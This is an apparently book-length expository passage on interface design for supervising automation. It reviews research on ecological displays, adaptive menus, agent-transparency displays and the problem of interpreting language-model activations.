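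The display also shows each valve's setting next to the flow through it, so the operator can see that a valve is blocked if it is set open but nothing flows. Operators at Three Mile Island could not make this comparison from the relief valve's light. The operator changes a setting by dragging its pointer with a mouse, as in direct manipulation. Like Shneiderman with his refinery diagram, Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to forget the computer and feel they were controlling the plant's inner workings.

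Unlike Heymann and Degani's method, ecological interface design suits quantities that change continuously, such as volume and heat, and it usually adds information to the display instead of removing it.

### Does it help with faults that nobody planned for?

Vicente and Rasmussen report a first test with novices and experts in the theory behind such plants. Both groups watched DURESS for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, using a physical display, which showed only the component settings and the goals, and a display that added the functional information from the middle of the hierarchy. Sometimes the plant ran normally, sometimes it had a single fault, and sometimes its behavior broke the laws of physics. After each sequence, participants recalled the final readings and diagnosed the state of the plant. They had no training in diagnosis and got no feedback, so the faults were unfamiliar to them.

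People diagnosed the plant better with the functional display, but mainly the experts benefited. The novices saw the same bars and lines but apparently couldn't make much use of them. In the terms used earlier, the display was sufficient for both groups, but mostly the experts understood it.

Accurate diagnosis was also associated with accurate memory for the functional readings, but had no significant relationship with memory for the physical ones. This fits the theory. People remembered the functional readings better when they used the functional display, but this is weaker evidence because the other display omitted those readings.

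Participants in this test did not control the plant and had only one session to get used to each display. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente ran a six-month comparison, which they report in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*. One group operated an interactive version of DURESS with an ecological display, and another operated it with a conventional piping diagram. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Overall, the group with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them faster.

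But individuals differed substantially, so a better average doesn't mean every operator will benefit. Borst, Visser and colleagues note that the participants in the six-month studies were students, and that the studies reported several limitations. Still, six months is long enough to rule out that the display helps only while it is new.

The advantage of ecological displays in routine control may fade with practice. In *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* (Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues, 2017), novice pilots learned to control the path and speed of a simulated aircraft. Those with an ecological display flew better at first and more consistently, but by the end of training the two groups did not differ significantly. If this holds elsewhere, the main reasons to use such displays are faster learning and help with faults.

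### Trials with nuclear operators

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes the most realistic test of unanticipated faults, which took place in a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six licensed crews from a real plant of the same design took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results are about the six turbine operators.

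Each crew used three kinds of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced one kept the same diagrams and added some graphics and small trend charts. The ecological one followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. Each crew went through three scenarios that plant procedures covered and three that they didn't. An expert scored how closely the operators followed solutions that specialists had worked out in advance, scoring the minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. The researchers adjusted the scores statistically for how difficult the operators had found the work.

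The ecological display was clearly better only for monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure (for the interaction of display, scenario and phase, F(2,9) = 6.08, p = .02). In the other situations the differences were negligible, and the three displays did not differ significantly when averaged over all situations. The team analyzed situation awareness separately and found a similar pattern, with an advantage only where operators had no procedure.

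An effect that appears in one of four situations could easily be a fluke, especially as each crew used each display in only one scenario without a procedure. But Lau and colleagues had predicted from the theory that the advantage would be greatest in those scenarios, which makes a fluke less likely. The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the ecological display, because the operators came from a plant with the traditional layout and had about seven hours of training for the trial.

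The prediction was only half right, though, because ecological displays didn't help operators solve the problem after the alarm. In the six-month study, people did correct faults faster, but they had months of practice on a plant with two tanks. For real plants, there is better evidence so far that the displays help operators notice a problem than that they help them decide what to do about it.

### Sensors, cost and crowded screens

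The funnel works only if sensors measure the plant's flows. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that existing sensors can't measure some of the higher-level quantities, though designers can sometimes calculate them from other readings. But this can defeat the display's purpose, because a flow calculated from a valve's setting will look normal even when the valve is blocked. Sensors are also noisy, and a designer's equations never match the plant exactly, so the figures will be slightly off even when the plant is working normally. Operators have to learn how large a mismatch is worth investigating.

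The analysis also takes a lot of work. Designers have to list the plant's purposes, balances, functions and components and find a good shape for each important relationship. Vicente and Rasmussen say that designers can't follow a set procedure because every kind of plant makes different demands. If the analysis leaves something out, the operator may have no way of knowing. In the shoe-tying example, a lace-tension meter would reveal a broken lace, but the imagined designer hadn't thought that tension mattered.

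Showing every level can also crowd the screen. Anokhin (2017) describes an earlier nuclear test in which participants typically thought the display would be good for training novices but was "too crowded with information" for them to grasp the situation easily. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, by researchers who had explored many such displays, also acknowledges several usability concerns. Anokhin cites a Halden finding that ecological displays could be very effective in combination with traditional ones. That seems sensible, since operators need procedures and alarms for anticipated faults.

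### When there is no law to draw

Better sensors and more patient designers could reduce most of these problems, but the method also needs a known law for the display to draw. Conservation of mass is ideal because it holds during any fault. A leak breaks the equation for an intact tank, which doesn't include the escaping water, but mass is still conserved. So if the readings don't add up, something is wrong with the plant or the sensors, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

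Designers have extended the method to aircraft, which also obey physical laws. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes a display that shows how steeply the aircraft can climb against a picture of the terrain ahead, so a pilot can see whether climbing straight ahead will clear a mountain.

The method is harder to apply where people's intentions drive events. Wong, Sallis and O'Hare (1998), in *The ecological approach to interface design*, noted that designers had traditionally used it for physically connected systems, and tried to extend it to such "intentional domains". Some results outside physics are encouraging. In *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, experienced army officers compared an ecological display with a version of an existing one, and six of seven measures favored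 the ecological display. But the measures covered matters such as reporting the state of friendly and enemy forces, finding information and workload. A display can show how much fuel a battalion has left, but no equation predicts what the enemy commander will do next.

Software can follow almost any rule a programmer writes. The 200-foot limit in the A320's rule for entering OPEN DESCENT was someone's choice, not a consequence of physics, and could have been 300 feet. A display of the aircraft's energy could show that it was sinking too fast, but the pilot couldn't use it to work out when the autopilot would change mode. The designer has to display that rule separately, along with every other rule that matters. If she forgets one, no inconsistency on the screen will reveal the omission.

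Some programs have rules a bit like conservation laws. In double-entry accounting, for example, debits must equal credits, and a display could make an imbalance obvious. But it wouldn't reveal a payment to the wrong person this way, because the debits and credits would still be equal.

Learned models are harder still, because nobody wrote the rules that connect their internal numbers to the task. Their arithmetic does obey some laws. For instance, the probabilities that a language model gives to all the possible next words always add up to one. A designer could draw this as a balance figure, but it would look perfect even while the model recommended ten times the right dose of a drug, because a wrong dose breaks no law of the model's arithmetic. A balance figure for water can reveal a leak because the leak shows up as missing water.

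An engineer could look for regular patterns in the model's internal numbers and have the display warn the operator when those patterns change. But the patterns come from past examples, and a change could mean either a mistake or just an unusual question. The engineer could also have the system display reasons for its answers, but the operator would have no conservation law to check them against.

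## What happens when the system adapts to its user?

The displays described so far follow fixed rules, so an operator who has learned to read the funnel can keep reading it the same way. An adaptive system changes its behavior or interface in response to its user or surroundings, so some of what the operator has learned can go out of date without her noticing.

An adaptive system can move a symbol, as when a menu puts frequently used commands at the top. It can also hide symbols, as Microsoft Office 2000 did by opening each menu in a short form that left out commands the user hadn't used for a while. Users could open the full menu with a click, but they couldn't see or edit the usage record that determined what the short menu showed. The system can also change a symbol's effect while leaving it in place. On many phones, the space bar accepts a correction that depends partly on what the owner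 has typed before, so the same keystrokes may produce a different word next month.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

Greenberg and Witten (1984), in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, tested a telephone directory that people searched through menus. It tracked the names each person looked up and gave the frequent ones a shorter path. People found names faster than with a fixed directory. Greenberg and Witten took this as evidence against the usual objections to adaptation, though they admitted that their example was "highly constrained".

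Another kind of adaptive menu did worse. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989), 63 people did 12 tasks with a fixed menu and 12 with one that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. People with the changing menu were significantly slower in the first 12 tasks. The type of menu made no difference in the second 12, but 81 percent of participants preferred the fixed one.

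A split menu is less disruptive, because it moves only a few frequent items above a dividing line and leaves the rest in their usual order. Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), tested three versions on 27 students: a fixed menu, one that could change after every selection, and an "adaptable" one in which the student chose the top items. The selections came from an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word, but the experimenters relabeled the commands as cities, drinks and occupations so that knowing Word wouldn't help. Students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and the experimenters compared the second rounds.

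The students took 307 seconds on average with the fixed menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. So each selection took about an eighth of a second longer on average with the adaptive menu than with the fixed one. The comparison was a bit unfair, because the experimenters had filled the top of the fixed menu with the four items they knew the students would need most, while a real designer would have to guess which items those were.

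The 22 students who arranged the adaptable menu sensibly were as fast with it as with the fixed one, but these times exclude the arranging, which took 142 seconds on average. They saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need more than 1,000 selections, or roughly five months of the assistant's work, to make up for the time spent arranging. Even so, 15 of the 27 students liked the adaptable menu best, while 8 preferred the adaptive menu and 4 the fixed one.

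Findlater and McGrenere tried to make the adaptive menu as predictable as they could. It reserved two of the top four places for recently used items and two for frequently used ones. Suppose Paris and Rome hold the "recent" places, and Oslo and Lima hold the "frequent" ones. Rome was used less recently than Paris, and Lima, with 12 uses, has been used less often than Oslo. If the user now picks Cairo, it moves to the top, and either Rome or Lima drops out of the top four. Rome drops out if the user has picked it fewer than 12 times. Otherwise, Lima does.

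The menu looks the same in both cases, so it fails Heymann and Degani's condition for prediction. A user could work out which item the menu will drop by counting every selection, but nobody does that.

### Why the results conflict

An illustration with invented numbers shows how adaptation can help or hurt. Say that a correctly predicted item takes 0.8 seconds to select, a wrong prediction adds 2.0 seconds of searching, and an item in a familiar fixed menu takes 1.2 seconds. If the predictions are right 70 percent of the time, the average is

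0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 1.4 seconds

The adaptive menu is then slower than the fixed one, although most of its predictions are right. The two menus are equally fast at 80 percent accuracy, where 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 1.2.

The break-even point depends on how well people know the fixed menu. If they don't know it and need 1.8 seconds to find an item, adaptation breaks even at 50 percent. This probably explains much of the telephone directory's success. It had over a thousand entries, so nobody could memorize their positions, and a shorter path saved several steps. A Word menu has around 15 items, and people soon learn where they are.

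The time lost to a wrong prediction matters as much. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared a version of Word that moved useful buttons out of their menus with one that copied them to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. In the illustration, copying might cut the time lost to a wrong prediction from 2.0 seconds to 0.8, because the user can go straight to the usual place. At 70 percent accuracy, the average would then be 1.04 seconds, less than with the fixed menu.

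The experiments mostly support this. Twenty-six people did realistic jobs in Word, such as completing a flowchart, and ranked the copying version highest. Eight others, who clicked on buttons as fast as they could, were significantly faster with the copying version than with ordinary Word. The moving version should have saved the most clicks, but its advantage was not quite significant, and some people complained that buttons shifted or disappeared from menus.

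Gajos and colleagues also think the pace of change matters. In earlier tests by Shneiderman and a colleague, a split menu that changed at most once per session did well, but the one that could change after every selection did badly.

Copying has a smaller drawback, which is that people have to remember to look at the extra toolbar. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) reports that people ignored helpful suggestions there 7 to 19 percent of the time. Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues avoided both problems with menus in which every item stays in its place, but the predicted items appear at once and the others fade in. In experiments with 48 people, these menus were faster than fixed ones when the predictions were accurate and not significantly slower when they weren't.

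### Is it better to be accurate or predictable?

A simple rule, such as "show the last eight commands", is easy to understand but may predict badly. A learned model may predict better, but users can't follow how it works. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) tested this tradeoff with 23 people and an extra toolbar of eight buttons. In the predictable version, the toolbar held the most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable version, the buttons changed at random, except that the experimenters controlled how often the needed one was there.

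| How the toolbar changed | Needed button was there | Time for the task | "Predictable" (1–7) | "In control" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 196 s | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| At random | 70% | 176 s | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Most recently used | 50% | 199 s | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Most recently used | 70% | 177 s | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Gajos and colleagues found that greater accuracy made people about 20 seconds faster, while predictability had no significant effect on speed. Both made people feel more in control. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction, and concluded that designers should take machine learning seriously as a way to adapt systems to their users.

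That is reasonable for toolbars, but it would be a stretch to apply it to control rooms.

 

A wrong prediction here wasted only a glance, because the ordinary buttons stayed where they were. But an operator who wrongly predicts what an autopilot will do may not have a chance to correct the mistake.

People also invented explanations for the random toolbar. Eleven of the 23 called it random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable, but in interviews participants often assumed it had a purpose and was trying to "guess" or "help". So users can believe they partly understand an adaptive system even when its behavior is random.

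### Forgetting what else the machine can do

An interface that brings up the usual commands also gives people less reason to look at the others. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) had beginners do a simple task in PowerPoint with either all 260 commands or only 44. Those with 44 found what they needed faster. Everyone then did a harder task with the full set and took a memory test on 20 commands they hadn't used. After a correction for guessing, those who had started with the full set recognized 7.1 of the 20 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who had started with the small set.

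The experimenters had chosen the 44 commands, so the system wasn't adapting to its user. The two groups also took about equally long to find advanced commands in the harder task. But later experiments with adaptive menus suggest the same thing. Findlater and Gajos report that accurate menus made people efficient but less aware of unused features, and that people then did worse on new tasks. An operator rarely uses emergency commands, so a control panel that adapted to her routine could hide the commands she needs when something goes wrong.

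### Shneiderman against Maes

At two conferences in 1997, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, who developed software agents at MIT. Shneiderman wanted interfaces that users could understand, predict and control. His best argument was that people who can see their options, act and undo the result learn what the system does and can take responsibility for what they do with it. If software acts on a guess about what they want, they may not know what it did or whether a mistake was theirs.

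Maes replied that direct manipulation had suited a time when one person managed a modest number of files. By 1997 ordinary people faced networks with far more information than they could look through, and the information changed while they weren't looking. Nobody can drag every incoming message to the right folder, so people have to delegate. She had already described an email agent that learned from its user's habits. The user set one confidence level at which the agent would suggest an action and a higher one at which it would act alone. A small cartoon face showed the agent's state, such as working or unsure.

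Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than advertised. Maes didn't want agents to replace visible controls, and she accepted that users should be able to understand and overrule them. The menu experiments don't settle the matter, because choosing from 15 items is easy for people to do themselves. Maes's argument is strongest where there is too much for anyone to inspect, and Shneiderman's where a mistake has serious consequences. Operators of large automated systems often face both conditions at once.

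### A feed with missing posts

Facebook's news feed is a case of delegation that many users didn't know about. Software selects which of their friends' posts appear. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom didn't know this. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and had concluded that the friend was hiding them or had drifted away.

The feed was accurate, since the posts it showed were real. But it was insufficient in the same way as the HOLD display, because it looked the same whether a friend had posted nothing or Facebook had left out the friend's post. When users saw no posts from a friend, they assumed the cause they already knew about.

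Eslami and colleagues then showed participants everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had selected. Those who hadn't known about the filtering were surprised and often angry, especially about missing posts from family and close friends. By the end of the session, though, most were satisfied with the selection. In a follow-up two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. Forty people is a small sample. Participants learned mainly that a filter existed, not how it worked, but this was enough to correct a false belief about their friends.

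### Automation that adapts to the operator

In a control room, adaptation can change who does the work. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) define the term as automation that increases or decreases in real time in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. A simple example is the computer in the Naval Research Laboratory's experiment, which took over when tracking became difficult. Regularly returning work to operators is meant to maintain their skills and situation awareness, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended.

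In their review, O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggests that it also helps operators notice and recover from automation failures. The systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members, for instance in how they interrupt. But the review found little guidance for designers on building such systems or for regulators on assessing them.

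The better understanding is a little surprising, because these systems add a kind of mode change that pilots already find hard to follow. The operator has to know both what the automation is doing and how it currently rates her. If it takes over because it rates her as overloaded, the display needs to show which tasks it has taken over and when it will return them. The benefit of regular involvement may outweigh this extra burden, as Endsley and Kiris's experiment would suggest.

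### Interfaces that AI makes for each user

Software can also build the whole interface around a person. *Usable AI* (Gajos and Weld, 2008) describes Supple++, a system that gives people a short test of how well they can point and click, then generates dialog boxes to suit their abilities. Eleven people with motor impairments were 26 percent faster with these than with the standard ones and made 73 percent fewer errors. Supple++ adapts once, at the start, so its users can still learn where everything is.

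Language models can now generate a new interface for every request. In *Generative UI* (2025), Google researchers had people compare different kinds of answer to a question, including pages built by a model. People strongly preferred the generated pages to ordinary chatbot text. They liked pages by human experts more, but judged the generated ones at least comparable about half the time. The comparison ignored waiting time, which could exceed a minute. It also measured which page people preferred, which is weak evidence of whether they could supervise a machine with it.

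Imagine with Claude, an experiment that Anthropic briefly offered in September 2025, went further. Its model generated the software while the person used it, with no functions written in advance. A button can therefore have a label before its function has been decided. Heymann and Degani's method can't check this display because the method starts from a description of the machine, and none exists. No one can write a manual for it either, and a colleague who comes to help may never have seen the screen before.

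A designer could limit the damage by borrowing from the copying toolbar and keeping the most important controls, such as stop and undo, in fixed places with fixed effects that engineers can test. The model would generate only a clearly marked part of the screen. An operator could then practice stopping the system until she could do it without looking, whatever the rest of the screen showed.

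## Does showing an automated system's reasoning help its operator?

Even an operator who can find the stop button without looking has to decide when to press it. This is hard when the automation chooses its own plans, as a ship's computer does when it picks a course through traffic. If the ship turns left, the computer may be avoiding a ferry that the operator hasn't noticed, or it may have misidentified a buoy as a boat, and the turn looks the same on the chart in both cases.

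One way to help the operator of an automated system, which researchers usually call an agent, is to display its current actions, the reasons for them, and its predictions of what will happen next. Like an ecological display, this provides seeing-into transparency, but it shows the reasons for a decision instead of the physics of a plant.

### Three levels of information

The most widely tested scheme for such displays is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe it along with three research programs that used it. The model sorts information about the agent into three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

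- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is.

One example is a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its screen has a small panel of icons that a soldier can read at a glance. At level 1, the panel shows where the robot is, where it is going, what resources it has left and its estimate of what the squad is doing. Level 2 adds an icon for the main consideration behind the robot's current action, such as time or resources. Level 3 adds predictions of how long the trip will take and what resources it will use. A fourth version also draws halos around some icons to mark uncertain information.

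If the robot leaves the road, the soldier sees only the detour at level 1. At level 2, she also sees that the detour is meant to save battery power, so she can object if the squad needs the supplies quickly. At level 3, she also sees the robot's estimate of how late it will be.

In an experiment with this screen, people watched a virtual street for threats while keeping track of the robot. With all three levels, they understood its reasons and predicted its future state better than with the first two. They reported no extra workload, and adding the halos made no further difference. The gain in understanding was small, accounting for roughly 6 percent of the variation in scores. The test also slightly favors the three-level display, since people who can see the robot's forecast should be better at saying what it will do.

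Another research program tested whether this information improves people's decisions. College students chose between plans that an agent suggested for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. With all three levels of information, they more often accepted the agent's correct advice and rejected its incorrect advice. In a follow-up study, people again made the best decisions with the most information, but this time they took longer to decide.

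The third program found that adding one detail can undo the benefit of giving reasons. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy while participants also did several other tasks. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people chose better routes and were less inclined to accept its suggestions uncritically. When it also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, they did about as badly as people who got no reason at all. Chen and colleagues think the time was ambiguous, and it is hard to know how to act on an hour-old report of fog. In a second experiment, where people also had information about the alternative route, giving reasons seemed to hurt those prone to complacency more than it helped anyone.

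### Seventeen experiments

Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for every experiment published between 2000 and the start of 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They found 17, the oldest from 2014, and just over half were military. Overall the results favored transparency, but they depended on the operator's task.

| Operator's job | Experiments | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
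|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | three found better decisions, one found no difference; speed varied | one measured it, with mixed results | no change |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | mostly better, with faster responses | the same or better | lower in three, higher in one |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | hardly measured | sometimes better | no clear pattern |

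The evidence is clearest when the system proposes a plan that the operator must accept or reject. The operator can use the reasons immediately, and the experimenter can count how often she decides correctly. People who only monitored a system had nothing to decide, so there was little performance to measure. The one monitoring study that measured performance, awareness and workload found no effect on any of them.

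Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in their review. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Some studies reported so few statistics that the reviewers couldn't calculate an average effect. The measures also differed. One study found a benefit to situation awareness when participants answered questions about the situation, but none when they rated their own awareness, and such ratings may mostly reflect confidence.

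### Nuclear crews

Some of the best evidence about supervising automation comes from licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments. The first two studied automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, such as a controller that adjusts one valve or an interlock that stops a pump from starting. The transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the relevant component and gave more detail on separate screens. In the second experiment, the system also announced what it was doing.

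Crews responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, they also rated their situation awareness higher, but only when the announcements included both what had failed and why.

In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting up a cold plant. Extra screens showed which step it had reached, what it would do next, what it had done and any alerts. Crews with these screens were no better at reaching the plant's goals than crews without them, and their awareness and workload were about the same. They also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less.

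Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with agents. That seems right, but between the experiments the automation became an agent and the information about it also moved to separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to follow both the plant and the agent, and that the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. If so, a display that put the agent's next step beside the valve it was about to open might have done better, but nobody tested one in these experiments.

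### Why the model isn't validated

In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on Chen's model and judged it neither verified nor validated. Verifying the model would require showing that designers can apply it consistently to displays. Designers had failed to do so. They put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single design. Even the laboratory that invented the model applied it inconsistently across its displays. If "level 2" means different things in two experiments, the results of one can't be used to confirm the results of the other.

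Validating the model would mean showing that its predictions come true. Skraaning and colleagues found that performance improved with each level only sometimes. The results for trust were occasionally strong, those for workload were mostly weak, and the few for situation awareness showed small effects or none. They also wanted a control condition with no display of the agent. Comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2 can show what the reasons add, but not whether people would have managed just as well without the display.

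This judgment concerns one model, and a display of reasons can still help even if nobody can say exactly which of the three levels it belongs to. But a designer can't use the levels as step-by-step instructions. Skraaning and colleagues also warn that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them.

### Does the benefit survive heavy traffic?

Operators most need help when a lot is happening, which is also when they have the least time to read. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, tested this with 34 ship's navigators. The agent was a system that automatically steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*,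 the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators about how they avoid collisions, then developed the displays used in the test in workshops with five.

The navigators interpreted what the system showed them in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four levels of transparency differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

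More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it was going to do. Complex traffic generally lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed understanding at every level of transparency. The exception was comprehension, the second of Endsley's three parts of situation awareness, because navigators with a more transparent display understood the system's reasoning even in complex traffic.

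So part of the benefit remains, plausibly because a display can give the reason for a turn however many ships are around, while the navigator still has to find each ship and keep track of where it is heading. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care when time is short. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the experiment is better evidence that they understood it than that they would have taken over at the right moment. The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense*, a summary of the thesis, says that transparency also makes it easier to decide whether to intervene, which is likely but a separate claim. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance.

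### How large is the effect?

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) combined results from a larger set of studies. Short (2026) reports its main figures in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-advised. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

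| Effect of transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on it | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An effect of −0.99 is large. If the unit is the standard deviation, as it normally is, the average person with a transparent display made fewer errors than about 84 percent of people without one. But when the automation failed, the reduction in errors was less than half as large as in routine work (−0.44), and the increase in people's dependence on the automation was about four times as large. Some of that dependence may have been justified. Operators are there largely to handle failures, so −0.44 is the more relevant figure for them.

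A second analysis from the same year was much less favorable. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) counts 81 studies in the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues and doubts that they are all comparable. She accepted 46 experiments and compared only those that added the same number of types of information. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports that one such comparison, of ten studies, did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. Overall, she found "little evidence" that transparency is a generalizable principle.

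The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. The average effect across a mixed set of displays can be large even if the effect varies too much for a designer to count on it in the next display. Ten studies, many of them small, could also easily miss a moderate benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the studies or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. If they had, the published average would overstate the true effect, so the 0.99 may be optimistic.

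### What the extra information costs

Extra information can create more work for the operator than it saves, especially if she could easily have worked it out herself. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, a robot reported that it saw an obstacle and was turning. Adding that it turned "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve people's awareness, presumably because they had already guessed the reason.

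In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023), people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. With the more transparent display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Gegoff and colleagues attributed the lower workload to their use of icons and graphics, since most earlier displays had used text.

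An operator's other tasks compete with the explanation for attention. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 US Army aviators four jobs at once: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. When the estimated workload got too high, a computer took over one of the jobs or offered to. Displaying the computer's state and reasons increased workload (p = .002), which the researchers had expected it to reduce. The aviators also understood and predicted the situation better without the display.

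This seems similar to the third nuclear experiment. In both, the display explained the automation to people whose main concern was something else, and it took up attention they needed for that. In the mission-planning experiments, people had to judge the automation's advice, so reading about it was part of the job. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment, is consistent with this, because extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation.

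Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanation until pilots ask for it. That may well reduce the clutter, but operators may not know when they need the explanation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who chose their own level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed level.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, researchers gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

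### Do operators catch the agent's mistakes?

The people in Gegoff's experiment got better at accepting good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. That is disappointing for an operator, whose job is mostly to reject bad advice. However, the students defending the base improved at both.

One possible reason is that people check less once they have an explanation. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, a 2023 study, greater transparency led people to verify the automation less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots also checked proposed diversions less when the system explained them. Checking less saves time when the advice is sound, but a convincing explanation for bad advice may stop the operator from checking it against the radar.

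An explanation should help most when the operator can compare it with something. Short asked people to decide whether to close a school based on snowfall forecasts, and gave some of them the raw data behind the forecasts. In one of her two experiments, the automation sometimes miscalculated, so the data could reveal the error. Across the experiments, the data tended to help more when the forecasts were right 70 percent of the time than when they were right 90 percent, though these were only trends. By contrast, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, a 2024 experiment, found no benefit from telling people how confident the automation was, which gave them nothing to check.

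### What the laboratory leaves out

Experiments like these need a right answer known in advance, such as which of two plans is better, so that the experimenter can count correct rejections. They are therefore a good test of whether people can use a reason to judge a proposal. They provide less evidence about decisions where experts would disagree, or where it takes hours to find out who was right.

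Laboratory experiments also make failures common. The advice in Gegoff's experiment was wrong in either 10 or 35 percent of cases, so people had good reason to keep checking it. If an agent is wrong once in ten thousand decisions, its operator may stop reading its explanations long before she sees a bad one, as Bainbridge would have predicted. An hour-long experiment is too short to show this effect.

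Short training could bias the results in either direction. People who have just learned a set of icons read them slowly, so the extra time they need may shrink with practice. But the benefit may also shrink, as it did for the student pilots with an ecological display, because people learn how the agent behaves without being told.

Most importantly, the experimenters could usually make sure that the reasons on the screen were the agent's real reasons. The agent that planned the base's defense was a simulation they could set up to reveal as much as they liked. Rajabiyazdi did use a learned model when she had 24 engineering students judge the condition of hydraulic parts, and she found no benefit from displaying its rationale. But she had limited the number and depth of the model's decision trees so that people could follow them.

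## Can the internal states of a learned AI model be put into symbols?

Rajabiyazdi could keep her model small because it had one narrow job. A language model that small would not make a useful chatbot. LLaMa2Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023, is small by current standards, but each of its layers produces 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. These numbers, called activations, make up the model's internal state. As with any learned model, no designer decided what the numbers would stand for.

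The engineers at Three Mile Island already knew that a valve is open or closed, but they wired the light to the wrong signal. An engineer who wants to display a language model's state first has to find out what the model's numbers represent, then describe that in words and check that the description is right.

### The case for symbols

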